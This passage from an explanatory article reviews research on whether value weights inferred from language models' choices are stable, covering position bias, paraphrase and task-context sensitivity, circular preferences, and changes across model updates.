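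Gaps in the specification are a plausible cause of the disagreement, but not the only one. Companies train their models on different data and towards different principles, which Zhang and colleagues say may explain some of the disagreement. Difficult requests may also produce both disagreement and mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because it drew its values from Claude's conversations and relied mainly on Claude models as judges. Their method is more useful for finding passages in a specification that need rewriting than for measuring any model's weights.

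### Does a weight describe anything stable?

Some failures are easy to detect. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which tried to estimate how much models would pay for features such as a view, reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. A formula fitted to Llama's answers would still produce weights, but they would be meaningless. Repeating the question is another simple check. In the doctor study, the most common pick accounted for 73% of repeated answers from a version of Mistral 7B and 99% from Gemma 3 4B.

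As a harder test, Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-laden sentences in their cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, fewer than 9% of the decisions changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text. Reversing the meaning of those sentences changed 23% of the decisions. So the models respond more to the values in a case than to its phrasing, although most decisions did not change even when the meaning was reversed.

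Other changes to the form of a prompt matter more. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept for an inconvenience such as a delay, and found that switching the prompt from English to another language changed the answers more than anything else, even for a Llama model whose answers were otherwise steady. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the dollar values inferred from a model depend on how the researcher asks the question. It also points out that people are inconsistent about prices, so a fair test would compare models with the people whose judgments they replace.

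Random variation between answers cannot explain all of this. Instead of asking questions repeatedly, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used the scores that a model computes for each possible answer before it gives one. Those scores also changed with how the options were presented. Some choices in the housing study were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), which no single set of weights can reproduce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier work that also found circular choices.

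The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life in a certain region or receiving $1 million. Only the task around the question changed. The model wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or just answered. The 50 outcomes stayed in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The ranking of world events, such as nuclear war, changed least.

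The rates of exchange were much less steady. If a model values one outcome at twice another in a news article and at five times the other in a Reddit post, the rate has changed by a factor of 2.5. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least steady of the five models on this measure, it was 3.68 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life nearly doubled. These figures compare the two most extreme of the five tasks, while the typical difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. Some pairs changed far more, but the largest figures are not very reliable because a ratio becomes erratic when one of the outcomes is worth almost nothing.

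In a related test on Llama 3.3 70B, significant differences appeared in 37% of comparisons between tasks, 10% of paraphrasing tests and 5% of tests that changed the randomness of the answers. A developer who tests only paraphrases could therefore conclude that a model's values are stable and miss the larger source of variation. Trhlik and colleagues add that asking a question on its own is also a context, and often an unusual one.

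An inferred weight is most safely read as a summary of how one version of a model behaves on one kind of case in one kind of task. It can predict further choices of the same kind even if the model does not store or use such a quantity. That is still enough to audit a particular tool if the test matches the tool's real use. An office that uses a tool to rank applicants from long case files would learn little from testing it on one-line summaries.

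It would also have to repeat the test after every update. Most of these studies cover models from 2024 to early 2026, and the newest models are from mid-2026. In July 2026 Chandak and colleagues reran their cases on GPT-5.6 Sol. Beneficence still had the largest share, at 68.7%, but since GPT 5.2 autonomy's share had roughly doubled, to 12.0%, and justice's had fallen from 14.2% to 5.9%. The usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases.
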